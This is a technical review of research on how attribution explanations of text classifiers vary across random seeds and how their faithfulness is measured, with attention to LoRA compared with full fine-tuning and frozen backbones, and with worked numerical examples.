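No published study seems to report how much the attributions of LoRA classifiers vary between seeds, which any comparison with full fine-tuning needs as a baseline. The nearest evidence comes from researchers at UCLouvain, who trained hundreds of copies of one classifier with either full fine-tuning or a frozen backbone. Copies with similar accuracy often gave different attributions for the same text, and freezing the backbone reduced the differences. LoRA trains more of the network than the frozen-backbone method, which trains only the head, and less than full fine-tuning, so the stability of its attributions might fall in between. But LoRA also starts from a random matrix that the other two methods don't have, which could make its attributions less stable than either's.

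### Two hundred copies of one classifier

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news reports. The runs used the same 8,000 articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF and differed only in their random seed.

Test accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers wanted to compare models of equal quality, so they looked for subsets in which the best and worst models did not differ significantly on 1,000 test articles. The 100 most accurate models, which scored from 95.4% to 96.6%, narrowly qualified as equivalent. The gap between the best and worst of them is 12 articles, which gives a z-value of 1.94 under the study's formula, against a cutoff of 1.96.

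They then explained two short news articles with a version of LRP adapted to transformers. For each article, they split the models' attributions into two halves, joined each half into one long list and correlated the lists, which approximates the correlation between two randomly chosen models. Among the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 for one article and 0.42 for the other. The 50 models with the most similar accuracy scores, all within 0.3 points of one another, had slightly lower correlations of 0.12 and 0.34.

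Three models trained with different random seeds all correctly classified a news report about a parliamentary motion. The attributions for two of them emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while those for the third emphasized political actors such as "parties" and "government". A reader who saw only the third attribution would get a quite different idea of how the classifier works.

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives. Training always converges to the same solution, so the attributions don't change between runs, but the model's accuracy was only 88.9%.

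### Signal and noise

*A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a way to summarise this variation. Let $a_{j,w}$ be the score of word $w$ in the model trained with seed $j$. The signal $S$ is the variance, across words, of the average scores. The noise $N$ is the variance between seeds, averaged over words:

$$S = \operatorname{Var}_w\bigl(\operatorname{Mean}_j a_{j,w}\bigr), \qquad N = \operatorname{Mean}_w\bigl(\operatorname{Var}_j a_{j,w}\bigr).$$

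The signal-to-noise ratio is $S/N$. Suppose two seeds give a three-word text the attributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The average attributions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and $S$ is their variance, 0.0422. The variances between seeds are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and $N$ is their average, 0.0067. The ratio is therefore 6.33.

These are population variances, which divide by the number of values. Sample variances, which divide by one less, give a ratio of 4.75 for the same data, so anyone publishing the ratio should specify which variance they used. The ratio is also above zero when the attributions are pure noise, because averages over a few seeds differ between words by chance. With $m$ seeds and sample variances, it is about $1/m$, which is negligible for 100 seeds but misleading for two.

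Doubling every score quadruples both the signal and the noise, so comparing the noise of two tuning methods requires checking whether one method's scores are simply larger.

### Freezing the backbone and rounding the weights

*Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations* (Bogaert and Standaert) appears to be the first direct test of whether tuning less of a model makes its attributions more stable. Bogaert and Standaert measured the amount of tuning in bits and called it the fine-tuning surface. The task was again to separate news from opinion with CamemBERT. They trained with 200 seeds and applied LRP to the 100 most accurate models.

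In one set of runs, they froze the backbone and trained only a classification head on the first token's final vector. They also rounded many of the weights in the trained models from both sets to 4 bits, using two number formats, FP4 and NF4.

| Training | Rounding afterwards | Average accuracy | Reported bits tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 96.0% | 3.5 billion |
| Full fine-tuning | FP4 | 96.7% | 74 million |
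| Full fine-tuning | NF4 | 96.1% | 74 million |
| Frozen backbone | None | 96.0% | 18 million |
| Frozen backbone | FP4 | 95.2% | 2.4 million |
| Frozen backbone | NF4 | 95.1% | 2.4 million |

(The figure of 74 million is puzzling. Going from 32 bits to 4 can shrink the count by a factor of eight at most, which would leave about 440 million.)

Freezing the backbone significantly reduced the noise on both a short and a long text. Rounding did not reduce the noise, and it tended to increase the variation for the frozen models. The signal did not differ significantly between the model types, so smaller scores probably don't explain why the frozen models had less noise. Bogaert and Standaert conclude that the number of tuned bits is a poor predictor of stability.

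The rounding result is less surprising than it looks, because different seeds had already led the models to different weights by the end of training, and rounding would have had to erase those differences. Because the rounding came after training, the result does not apply to QLoRA, where rounding comes first.

The frozen models also trained for longer, with 20 epochs against two for full fine-tuning. Some of their extra stability might come from this, because a head that has nearly converged depends less on its starting weights. A frozen backbone also differs from LoRA in that its internal vectors are the same in every run, whereas each LoRA run changes them differently.

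Bogaert and Standaert qualify their own more encouraging result, arguing that freezing hides the variation more than it removes it. The frozen backbone comes from a pretraining run that also involved random choices, and a different run might have led to different attributions. Testing this would require pretraining many backbones, which is usually too expensive. The frozen and fully fine-tuned models also emphasised different words on average, so the stable attributions are not just a less noisy version of the unstable ones. On the short text, the frozen models gave more weight to the French words for "police officers" and "rushed", while the fully fine-tuned models gave more to the closing phrase "according to the journalists".

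### Correlation with the average attribution

The signal-to-noise ratio does not measure whether the scores of different words change together. In the worked example, swapping the two seeds' scores for the second word gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Each word's average and variance stay the same, so the ratio is still 6.33. But the correlation between the two attributions rises from 0.80 to 0.96, because the words' relative importance is now much more similar across the two seeds.

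For this reason, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* recommends correlating each attribution with the average of the others, then averaging the results over seeds. This measure has its own limitation, since it does not detect a constant added to every score in an attribution. The paper therefore suggests using correlation to compare many settings and box plots for individual words to look for absolute differences.

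Correlations with an average are higher than correlations between pairs of models, because averaging removes noise from one side. If every pair of $m$ models correlates at $\rho$ and their scores have equal variance, each model's correlation with the average of the others is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/(m-1)}},$$

which is close to $\sqrt{\rho}$ when $m$ is large. The earlier correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 would become about 0.38 and 0.64 on this scale. Without the conversion, a reader might think that stability had improved between the two papers when only the measure had changed.

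By the new measure, attributions were again more consistent across models with a frozen backbone. For a short text, the researchers kept only the seven highest-scoring words of each attribution. Across the 100 frozen models, these came to 10 different words in total, while across the 100 fully fine-tuned models they included most of the words in the text.

### Marker words, classes and tasks

Stability differed widely between the two news articles in the first study, which suggests that it depends heavily on the text. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) examined this using full fine-tuning on 10,000 artificial ten-word sentences. Every sentence in one class contained "John", and every sentence in the other contained "James". The selected models all reached 100% accuracy, and their attributions were almost perfectly stable, with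 high scores only for the name. Shuffling the words within the sentences made the attributions slightly less stable.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" defined the second class. The models still solved the task, but for that class the correlation with the average attribution fell to about 0.7, equivalent to about 0.5 between pairs of models. An absent word can't receive a score, so the scores went to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

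Those scores are fairly stable, although no word in the sentence is a reason for the label. For example, deleting "today" from such a sentence wouldn't turn it into a "John" sentence. A fairly high stability score can therefore result from a tendency the models share, such as responding to certain positions, so it is weak evidence that the attributions are faithful.

The largest differences in stability were between real tasks. Models that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with about 96% for news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference in stability, but the two tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and text length. In an earlier master's thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) compared two French tasks, the press articles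 and a set of positive and negative reviews, and concluded that a task's difficulty is decoupled from the stability of its explanations. The number of strong marker words may matter more than difficulty, but the experiments don't separate the two.

A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore report stability for each class and for several kinds of text. If film reviews contain an obvious word such as "terrible", attributions might look stable under both methods, but that would be little evidence of stability on reviews whose verdict depends on tone.

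### Variation among human readers

People also give different reasons for the same judgement. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to classify short press excerpts and highlight the words that led to their decision. They compared the highlights for 10 excerpts with LRP attributions from 100 fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models.

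Neither the human readers nor the models were consistently more stable. The readers agreed more than the models about the single most important word, but the models agreed more when the comparison covered every word. Readers were more consistent on opinion pieces, and models on news. The models' correlation with the average attribution levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion.

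The selection of texts probably favoured the human readers, because the 10 excerpts came from a set of 16, out of 60, that all 26 students in the first round had classified the same way. On one of the 10, an opinion piece, all 42 people chose "opinion", but 57 of the 100 models chose "news". The models that chose "news" emphasised almost entirely different words from those that chose "opinion".

Grouping the models' scores into four levels, like the highlighter colours, brought their stability closer to that of the human readers. Bogaert and colleagues caution that grouping creates many tied scores, which can raise a correlation without making the explanations more alike.

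The researchers also plotted the models' attributions to look for a few typical explanations, each shared by many models, but saw no clear clusters. For these texts, the variation looks more like a continuous spread, so reporting two or three "main" explanations instead of one may not summarize it well.

Human disagreement may be a fair standard for plausibility, because it suggests how many different explanations a reader might accept. It is a weaker justification for variation between models, because the 100 models had the same pretraining and training texts, while two people who highlight different words have different experience of the language.

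### Drift during training

Attributions can also change within a single training run. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* measures this as explanation drift. It takes the absolute value of every word's score, divides by the total and compares the result with the previous epoch's:

$$D_t = 1 - \rho_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the rank correlation between the two attributions, averaged over a fixed set of examples. The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

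The experiments used two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, fully fine-tuned for five epochs with three seeds. The tasks were SST-2 and judging whether a sentence answers a question. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every setting, and in ordinary training accuracy rose by a point or less after that.

The agreement on epoch 3 is much weaker evidence than it seems. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, their median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. The average at epoch 2, $(D_2 + D_3)/2$, is above the median, and the average at epoch 3 equals it, so the rule selects epoch 3 whatever the size of the drift. Values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which would mean that the attributions were changing drastically throughout, lead to the same choice as values close to zero. A fixed threshold, or a comparison with the variation between seeds, would be more informative.

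Comparing absolute values also misses changes in sign. If a word switches from strong evidence for a class to equally strong evidence against it, the measured drift can be zero.

In the second experiment, the researcher gave the models a shortcut by adding an artificial token, different for each label, to the start of 80% of the training examples. The validation examples were left unaltered. The token's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3. At that epoch, accuracy on the clean validation set was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in ordinary training, a loss that would be hard to notice without an ordinary run to compare against.

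Attributions stabilised at epoch 3 with and without the shortcut, so stable attributions may only mean that the model has settled on a bad clue. An engineer who kept the checkpoint at the stabilisation point, as the paper suggests, would have chosen one close to the peak of the shortcut's influence. The shortcut was visible in the share of attribution on the artificial token, but measuring that share requires knowing which token to watch.

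None of these runs used LoRA. Its higher learning rate and updates that start at zero could well make its attributions change at a different rate during training. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same epoch might then confuse a difference between the methods with a difference in how far training has progressed.

### What LoRA's random matrix and new head should add

With no direct measurements, the best available guide is a calculation. Take the simplest network that has both a backbone and a head, with score $f(x) = v^\top Wx$. The matrix $W$ starts at its pretrained value $W_0$ and the head $v$ starts at random. Suppose the score for one training example $x$ is too low by an amount $e$, and training takes one small step of gradient descent on half the squared error. To first order in the learning rate $\eta$, the input gradient becomes

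$$\nabla f \approx W_0^\top v + \eta e\,W_0^\top W_0 x + \eta e\,|v|^2 M x.$$

The matrix $M$ is zero for a frozen backbone, the identity for full fine-tuning and $s^2A^\top A$ for LoRA, where $s = \alpha/r$ as before.

The first term varies with the random head under all three methods, and longer training does not necessarily remove that variation. In this model with $W$ frozen, every training step changes $v$ by a linear combination of the training examples' hidden vectors $W_0x$. Training therefore does not change the component of the initial head that is orthogonal to all of these vectors. This component has no effect on the training scores, but it still contributes to the input gradient.

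The last term contains the variation unique to LoRA, because the term's direction depends on the random $A$, as in the two-feature example. If $A$ has independent normal entries, scaled so that $A^\top A$ averages to the identity, the expected squared length of the random part of $A^\top Ax$ is $(n+1)/r$ times that of $x$, where $n$ is the number of input features and $r$ is the rank. For $n = 768$, this factor is about 96 at rank 8 and 12 at rank 64.

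Whether this is visible depends on how much the update contributes to the attribution. Suppose the head is held fixed, the scores average about zero, and the part of the attribution that all seeds share is ten times as long as the update's average contribution and perpendicular to it. The signal-to-noise ratio would then be $101/96$, or about 1.05, at rank 8 and about 8.4 at rank 64. If the update contributed half as much, the ratio at rank 8 would be about 4.2.

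A different $A$ should therefore change a LoRA classifier's attributions even if the head, data order and dropout stay the same. The change should be larger at low ranks and after training that moves the model further.

The calculation can't show whether LoRA is less stable than full fine-tuning overall. It suggests that full fine-tuning produces hardly more variation than training with a frozen backbone, because $M$ isn't random in either case, but Bogaert and Standaert found a clear difference. Much of the noise in fully fine-tuned models must therefore come from something that a single step in a linear network leaves out, probably the growth of small differences over many updates to a deep network. LoRA might limit that growth by restricting the update, and the benefit could outweigh the extra noise from $A$.

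The variation in accuracy across seeds only hints at whether attributions survive retraining. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, LoRA's accuracy varied more than full fine-tuning's at the preset learning rate, mostly because three of the 15 LoRA runs scored between 77.7% and 80.7%. After the learning-rate search, it varied barely more. Difficult training data can make the seed matter far more. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a Llama-2 model tuned with QLoRA on data with 40% of the labels flipped lost no accuracy with one seed, lost 11% with another and collapsed with a third. Differences between the attributions of such runs would mostly reflect which runs had failed.

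Alderete and colleagues did not keep their trained weights, so nobody can compute attributions for those runs. Even with the weights, the cause of any variation would be unclear, because a single seed set the head's initialization, the data order and the random $A$.

Separate seeds would solve this. Suppose two choices of $A$ give a word scores of 0.7 and 0.5 with one head, and 0.5 and 0.3 with another. The variance of the four scores is 0.02. Averaged over the heads, the scores for the two choices of $A$ are 0.6 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.01, so $A$ accounts for half of the variance. By the same calculation, the heads account for the other half. A real experiment would need more choices of each, and repeated runs with different data orders.

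If $A$ affected the attributions, an engineer could make LoRA attributions look more stable by using the same $A$ in every run. Bogaert and Standaert's objection to the frozen backbone would apply here too, because some of the agreement between runs would come from sharing one arbitrary draw of $A$.

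## Whether attributions of text classifiers remain faithful

Attributions can stay similar after retraining and still be wrong, as they did for sentences whose class depended only on the absence of "John", where the scores were fairly stable. The usual tests of faithfulness remove words and record how the output changes. Their results also depend on the classifier's confidence and its reaction to incomplete text, so they can rank LoRA and full fine-tuning differently even when both sets of attributions are exact. The two most relevant experiments, both from 2024, are early results. One compares generative models before and after LoRA but includes no fully fine-tuned model. The other includes classifiers with only their bias terms tuned, but mostly averages their results with those of fully fine-tuned classifiers.

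### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness measures how far the class score falls when the highest-scoring words disappear. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the lowest-scoring words disappear and the supposedly important ones remain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, average both over every number of removed words. For a text $x$ of $N$ words,

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \text{top } i})\bigr], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \text{bottom } i})\bigr],$$

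where $f$ is usually the probability of the predicted class. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Simpler versions pick one set of important words $r$ and compute $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r})$ and $f(x) - f(r)$.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same attributions differently. Take "Funny, not bad" and the crude classifier $f = 3nb - 2b$, where $n$ and $b$ are 1 if "not" and "bad" are present and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients rank the words "not", "funny", "bad". Removing them one by one in that order leaves the score 3, 3 and 1 below its original value, an average drop, or comprehensiveness, of 2.33. Occlusion ranks them "not", "bad", "funny", which gives drops of 3, 1 and 1 and a lower, and therefore worse, comprehensiveness of 1.67. For sufficiency, the words are removed in reverse order and a smaller average drop is better. The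 drops are 1, 1 and 1 for integrated gradients and 0, 1 and 1 for occlusion, so occlusion has the better sufficiency, 0.67 against 1. Both methods describe the classifier correctly by their own definitions.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested how often six metrics gave a relatively faithful explanation a better score than a random one, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. This supports using those two metrics to choose an attribution method for a given classifier. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is a different use, because the classifier changes too.

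### What else the scores measure

Edin and colleagues show the problem with two linear classifiers of four features. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every feature equals 1, the weights are the exact attributions. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first classifier and 0.90 for the second, and sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 0.50 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The second classifier does better on both metrics only because it relies on fewer features.

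The two-feature example of LoRA training has the same problem. Full fine-tuning ended with weights of (0.5, 0.5), and LoRA with a frozen $A$ ended with (0.8, 0.2). Their attributions have comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.90, so a researcher could conclude that LoRA makes attributions more faithful, even though both sets of attributions are exact.

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to find the highest and lowest scores that any order of removal could produce for that classifier and text, and rescale:

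$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Both four-feature classifiers then have a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, about 3.6 million for ten words, so the paper provides a faster search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one trained language model and 0.8 for another, and normalising could change which model ranked as more faithful.

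Normalising fails when a classifier relies equally on every input feature. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), either order gives 0.75, so the highest and lowest scores are the same and the formula divides zero by zero. Real classifiers won't be exactly even, but when the highest and lowest scores are close, a small change in the output can change the normalised score a lot.

Differences in confidence also distort comparisons of faithfulness. Suppose removing the top-attributed words lowers one classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.59 and another's from 0.80 to 0.50. The drops are 0.40 and 0.30, so the first classifier's attributions look more faithful by 0.10. But removing the same number of random words lowers the first classifier's probability by 0.10 and the second's by only 0.02. Subtracting these drops leaves 0.30 and 0.28, a gap of 0.02.

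The choice of scale matters even after this correction. In logits, the corrected drops are 1.73 and 1.27, a gap that is harder to dismiss. Doubling every logit makes a classifier more confident without changing which words it depends on, but it can raise or lower comprehensiveness. If removing the top words takes the logit from 4 to 2, the probability falls by 0.10. After doubling, the logit goes from 8 to 4 and the probability falls by 0.02. If the logit instead goes from 1 to −1, the probability falls by 0.46 before doubling and 0.76 after. LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with different confidence, so researchers should fix the scale in advance and report the random drop for each classifier.

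*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) makes the kind of comparison that Edin and colleagues question. It compares ordinary classifiers with ones trained by REGEX, a procedure meant to improve robustness and explanations. REGEX improved sufficiency and comprehensiveness for all five attribution methods in most settings. The study also scored a random attribution, and if REGEX changed that score too, the improvements may not mean that the explanations became more faithful.

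Holding the selected words fixed shows how much of a score comes from the classifier. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models of similar size, with three seeds each, and computed sufficiency for words that people had marked as relevant. The scores were positive across tasks for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind. A negative score means the classifier was more confident in the correct label when it saw only the marked words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the remaining context affects the prediction. They varied the pretrained model rather than the tuning method, but a different tuning method could shift the score in the same way.

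### Text with missing words

All these tests rely on the classifier handling incomplete text sensibly. Deleting words leaves ungrammatical fragments, and replacing words with a mask token also creates unfamiliar input. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas a faithfulness test masks anything from none to all of them. They also expect ordinary fine-tuning to make the model lose its ability to handle the mask token. Left-to-right models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used the end-of-text token instead.

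LoRA and full fine-tuning may differ in how much of the pretrained model's response to mask tokens they preserve. If no training text contains the mask token, neither method trains that token's embedding on the task, but both change the layers that process it. In Xia's CLIP experiments, LoRA preserved much more of the model's original accuracy on unrelated images than full fine-tuning did. LoRA could also preserve more of the original response to masked text, but those experiments didn't test this.

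Preserving the pretrained response to masks wouldn't necessarily make the test better. Masked language models learn to guess hidden words from their context. Given "Funny, ____ bad", a classifier that has kept this ability may infer "not", so its score may hardly fall even though "not" decides the label. A classifier that has lost the ability might react to the mask arbitrarily, and its score could fall further, which would make its attributions look more faithful.

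Subtracting the random drop corrects for a classifier that reacts equally to any missing word. The correction is incomplete if the reaction depends on which word is missing. For example, a classifier might become less confident whenever an adjective is missing, because sentences without adjectives are rare in its training data. An attribution that always ranked adjectives first would then score well, regardless of what the adjectives meant.

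Before comparing attributions, researchers can test how sensitive each classifier is to missing words by masking random words at several rates and plotting its accuracy. If the LoRA and fully fine-tuned classifiers start at the same accuracy but one classifier's accuracy falls much faster, their comprehensiveness scores aren't directly comparable.

### Training on masked text

One remedy is to train the classifier on masked text, so that such text is no longer unfamiliar to it. An earlier method, ROAR, removes the words that an attribution ranks highest and retrains the classifier on what remains. This takes a lot of compute, and the pattern of missing words can reveal the label. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs with random features removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the input, and runs the faithfulness test on that copy.

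The test limits its removals to what the copy saw in training. If the input has $T$ features and the explanation selects $s$ of them, the test removes a random share

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta T}{s}\right)$$

of the selected features, where $\alpha_0$ is the share the researcher originally wanted to remove. Take a text of 100 words, an explanation of 40 words, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The researcher wanted to remove 20 words, but the limit reduces $\alpha$ to 0.25, so the test removes 10. It then records how much accuracy falls.

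To validate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to attributions from established methods, including Grad-CAM for images and integrated gradients for text, which gave them attributions in a known order of quality. F-Fidelity recovered that order much better than ordinary deletion in some of the image experiments. On SST-2 and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ordinary deletion already recovered it almost perfectly. The text classifiers in that comparison were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. The experiment also compared different attributions of one classifier, so it doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank two classifiers tuned in different ways.

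A 2026 definition makes familiarity with the altered input a condition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, such as masking single words. The first condition is agreement. If the attribution predicts a change of $\hat{\Delta}$ in the output and the intervention produces a change of $\Delta$, then

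$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second condition is validity, which requires the model's training to have included such altered inputs or explicitly prepared it for them.

A claim that an attribution is faithful should specify the intervention, as "Funny, not bad" shows. Removing "not" lowers the crude classifier's score by 3. Occlusion predicts this drop exactly, while integrated gradients predict a drop of 1.5. Removing both "not" and "bad" lowers the score by only 1. Summing the two words' integrated gradients gives this drop correctly, while summing their occlusion scores gives 4. Occlusion is therefore faithful for single deletions but not for this pair, and the reverse is true of integrated gradients.

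Under this definition, an ordinary LoRA or fully fine-tuned classifier fails the validity condition for masking, no matter how well its attributions predict the results. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues meet the condition by masking tokens throughout the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter generative model. They say their approach also applies to fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees.

If a model is retrained on masked text, the test may no longer measure the original classifier. Suppose the original is the LoRA model with weights of (0.8, 0.2), and a researcher trains a linear copy on the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with target score 1. No weights fit all three exactly, and least squares gives (0.67, 0.67). The mirror-image LoRA run, with weights of (0.2, 0.8), leads to the same copy. A deletion test on that copy gives both attributions the same score, regardless of which classifier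 they came from.

Masked training has therefore erased the difference that a comparison of tuning methods is meant to detect. A real copy starts from the original weights and might keep more of the original's preferences, especially after brief training. Researchers can check this by comparing the copy's attributions with the original's. If they agree less than the attributions of two models trained normally with different seeds, the test provides little evidence about the original.

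Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the problem by using the mask-trained model as the classifier. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens (0% to 100%) in the other half. At test time they mask the most important tokens in steps, recalculating the attribution after each step, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. They also use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts still resemble the training data. They tested RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets with five seeds each, and found occlusion-based attributions more faithful than gradient-based ones.

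The same procedure would work for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning if both classifiers are trained on masked text. The results would apply to mask-trained classifiers, but not necessarily to ordinary ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar argue that language models have enough spare parameters to learn about masks as well as the task. That argument needs checking for LoRA, because a rank-8 update has far fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning.

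### Generative models before and after LoRA

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin et al., 2024) measured faithfulness before and after LoRA tuning. The researchers tuned three generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, using LoRA at rank 32 for ten epochs. The models classified text by generating a label word, and the researchers calculated attributions for that word. They did not fully fine-tune any model, so the study can show what changed with LoRA training but not whether full fine-tuning would have changed it differently.

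The tasks were e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), FEVER, and MedicalBios (identifying a person's medical occupation). All three come with words that people marked as relevant. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the top-scoring words in each text, as many as people had marked there, and counted how often the predicted label changed. The table shows these flip rates, in percent, for input times gradient. The last two columns subtract the flip rate for masking random words.

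| Task and model | Top words, before | Top words, after | Excess over random, before | Excess over random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 41.3 | −0.3 | 14.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 46.0 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B | 22.7 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| FEVER, Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 16.3 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
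| MedicalBios, Mistral-7B | 28.4 | 16.8 | 22.9 | 14.2 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2-7B | 37.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| MedicalBios, Llama-3-8B | 28.8 | 18.8 | 24.3 | 17.9 |

The large increases on e-SNLI mostly reflect the models learning the task. Before tuning, their accuracy was between 31% and 38%, close to chance for three labels. The two Llama models predicted "entailment" for over 80% of the examples, and masking every word in the input never changed the answers of Mistral or Llama-2. No attribution can score well on a model that gives the same answer for every input. Any successful training, including full fine-tuning, would probably raise the flip rate.

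On FEVER, the excess of the flip rate over the rate for random words rose for all three models. The increases were small, between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points, or about 5 to 14 texts in a test set of 300. The raw flip rate fell for Mistral and Llama-3, which alone would suggest a loss of faithfulness, but the rate for random words fell further.

On MedicalBios, where the untuned models were already between 83% and 90% accurate, both the raw rate and the excess fell. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the tuned models had learned more clues, so masking a few no longer changed the answer. Greater confidence could have the same effect, because the predicted label changes only when another label scores higher. Measuring the drop in logits would help distinguish these explanations.

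Dividing by the random rate instead of subtracting it reverses the MedicalBios result. For Mistral, masking the top words was 5.2 times as effective as masking random words before tuning and 6.3 times as effective afterwards. For Llama-3, the ratio rose from 6.4 to 21, but the random rate after tuning was 0.89%, or one text in a test set of about 112. These figures are not enough to conclude that LoRA made attributions more or less faithful on this task.

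The attributions had room for improvement. In seven of the nine tuned cases, masking the words that people had marked changed more labels than masking the words that the best attribution method selected. The exceptions were Mistral on e-SNLI, where the two tied, and Mistral on MedicalBios, where the attribution did better.

Attributions also became more plausible after tuning, as measured by the F1 score between the words they selected and the words people had marked. For Llama-2 and input times gradient, the score rose from 35.4 to 46.4 on e-SNLI and from 31.0 to 38.1 on FEVER, but fell from 37.8 to 35.4 on MedicalBios. Randomly chosen words scored 26.5 on e-SNLI, 33.9 on FEVER and 22.0 on MedicalBios, so the untuned model's attributions were worse than random on FEVER. During tuning on FEVER, the F1 score rose with accuracy, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97 across the three models.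 This suggests that the gain in plausibility came from learning the task, not from a property specific to LoRA.

Llama-2's scores became less concentrated as well. Fayyaz and colleagues measured skewness, which for scores $a_i$ with mean $\bar a$ is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Mean}_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^3}{\bigl[\operatorname{Mean}_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^2\bigr]^{3/2}}.$$

Skewness fell from 3.37 to 1.42 for input times gradient. For comparison, in a text of 20 tokens where some score 1 and the rest score 0, skewness is 4.1 with one high-scoring token, 2.7 with two and 1.5 with four. Scaling every score by the same factor doesn't change skewness, so a uniform drop in scores can't explain the fall.

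As with the building rules, less concentrated scores are not necessarily more or less faithful. Fayyaz and colleagues compared LoRA with no tuning, so their result also does not show whether LoRA's attributions are more concentrated than those from full fine-tuning.

### Bias-only tuning and label words

*Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers more similar to those discussed here. It compares classifiers that have a new head with classifiers that score label words, using two sizes of BERT and the larger RoBERTa on e-SNLI and tweet sentiment. Each task had six training sets, ranging from eight examples to the full data (almost 12,000 tweets or 549,000 sentence pairs).

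The label-word group contained three variants. One used a hand-written prompt and updated all parameters, another used the same prompt with BitFit, a PEFT method, and the third updated all parameters after an automatic search for a prompt. The main results average all three variants, as do the breakdowns by attribution method and by pretrained model, so differences between the label-word group and the classifiers with a head don't isolate the effect of PEFT.

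With few training examples, attributions from the label-word classifiers matched people's markings significantly better. The difference wasn't significant with the two largest training sets, but that doesn't show it was zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that label-word classifiers learn the task faster. Fayyaz and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the attributions in their study also became more plausible as accuracy improved.

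Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the top-scoring words in steps of 10% and measuring how quickly performance fell, then compared this with the effect of masking the words people had marked. Faithfulness depended on the attribution method. With Shapley values, the classifiers with a head had more faithful attributions than the label-word classifiers at every training size. Attention weights from the label-word classifiers were the least faithful at every size.

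Mask tokens complicate this comparison. A label-word classifier is trained on texts that each contain a mask token where the label word belongs, while a classifier with a head is ordinarily fine-tuned on texts without any. When the test masks words, the label-word classifier may process each mask as another gap to fill, so the two kinds of classifier could respond differently even if they depend on the same words.

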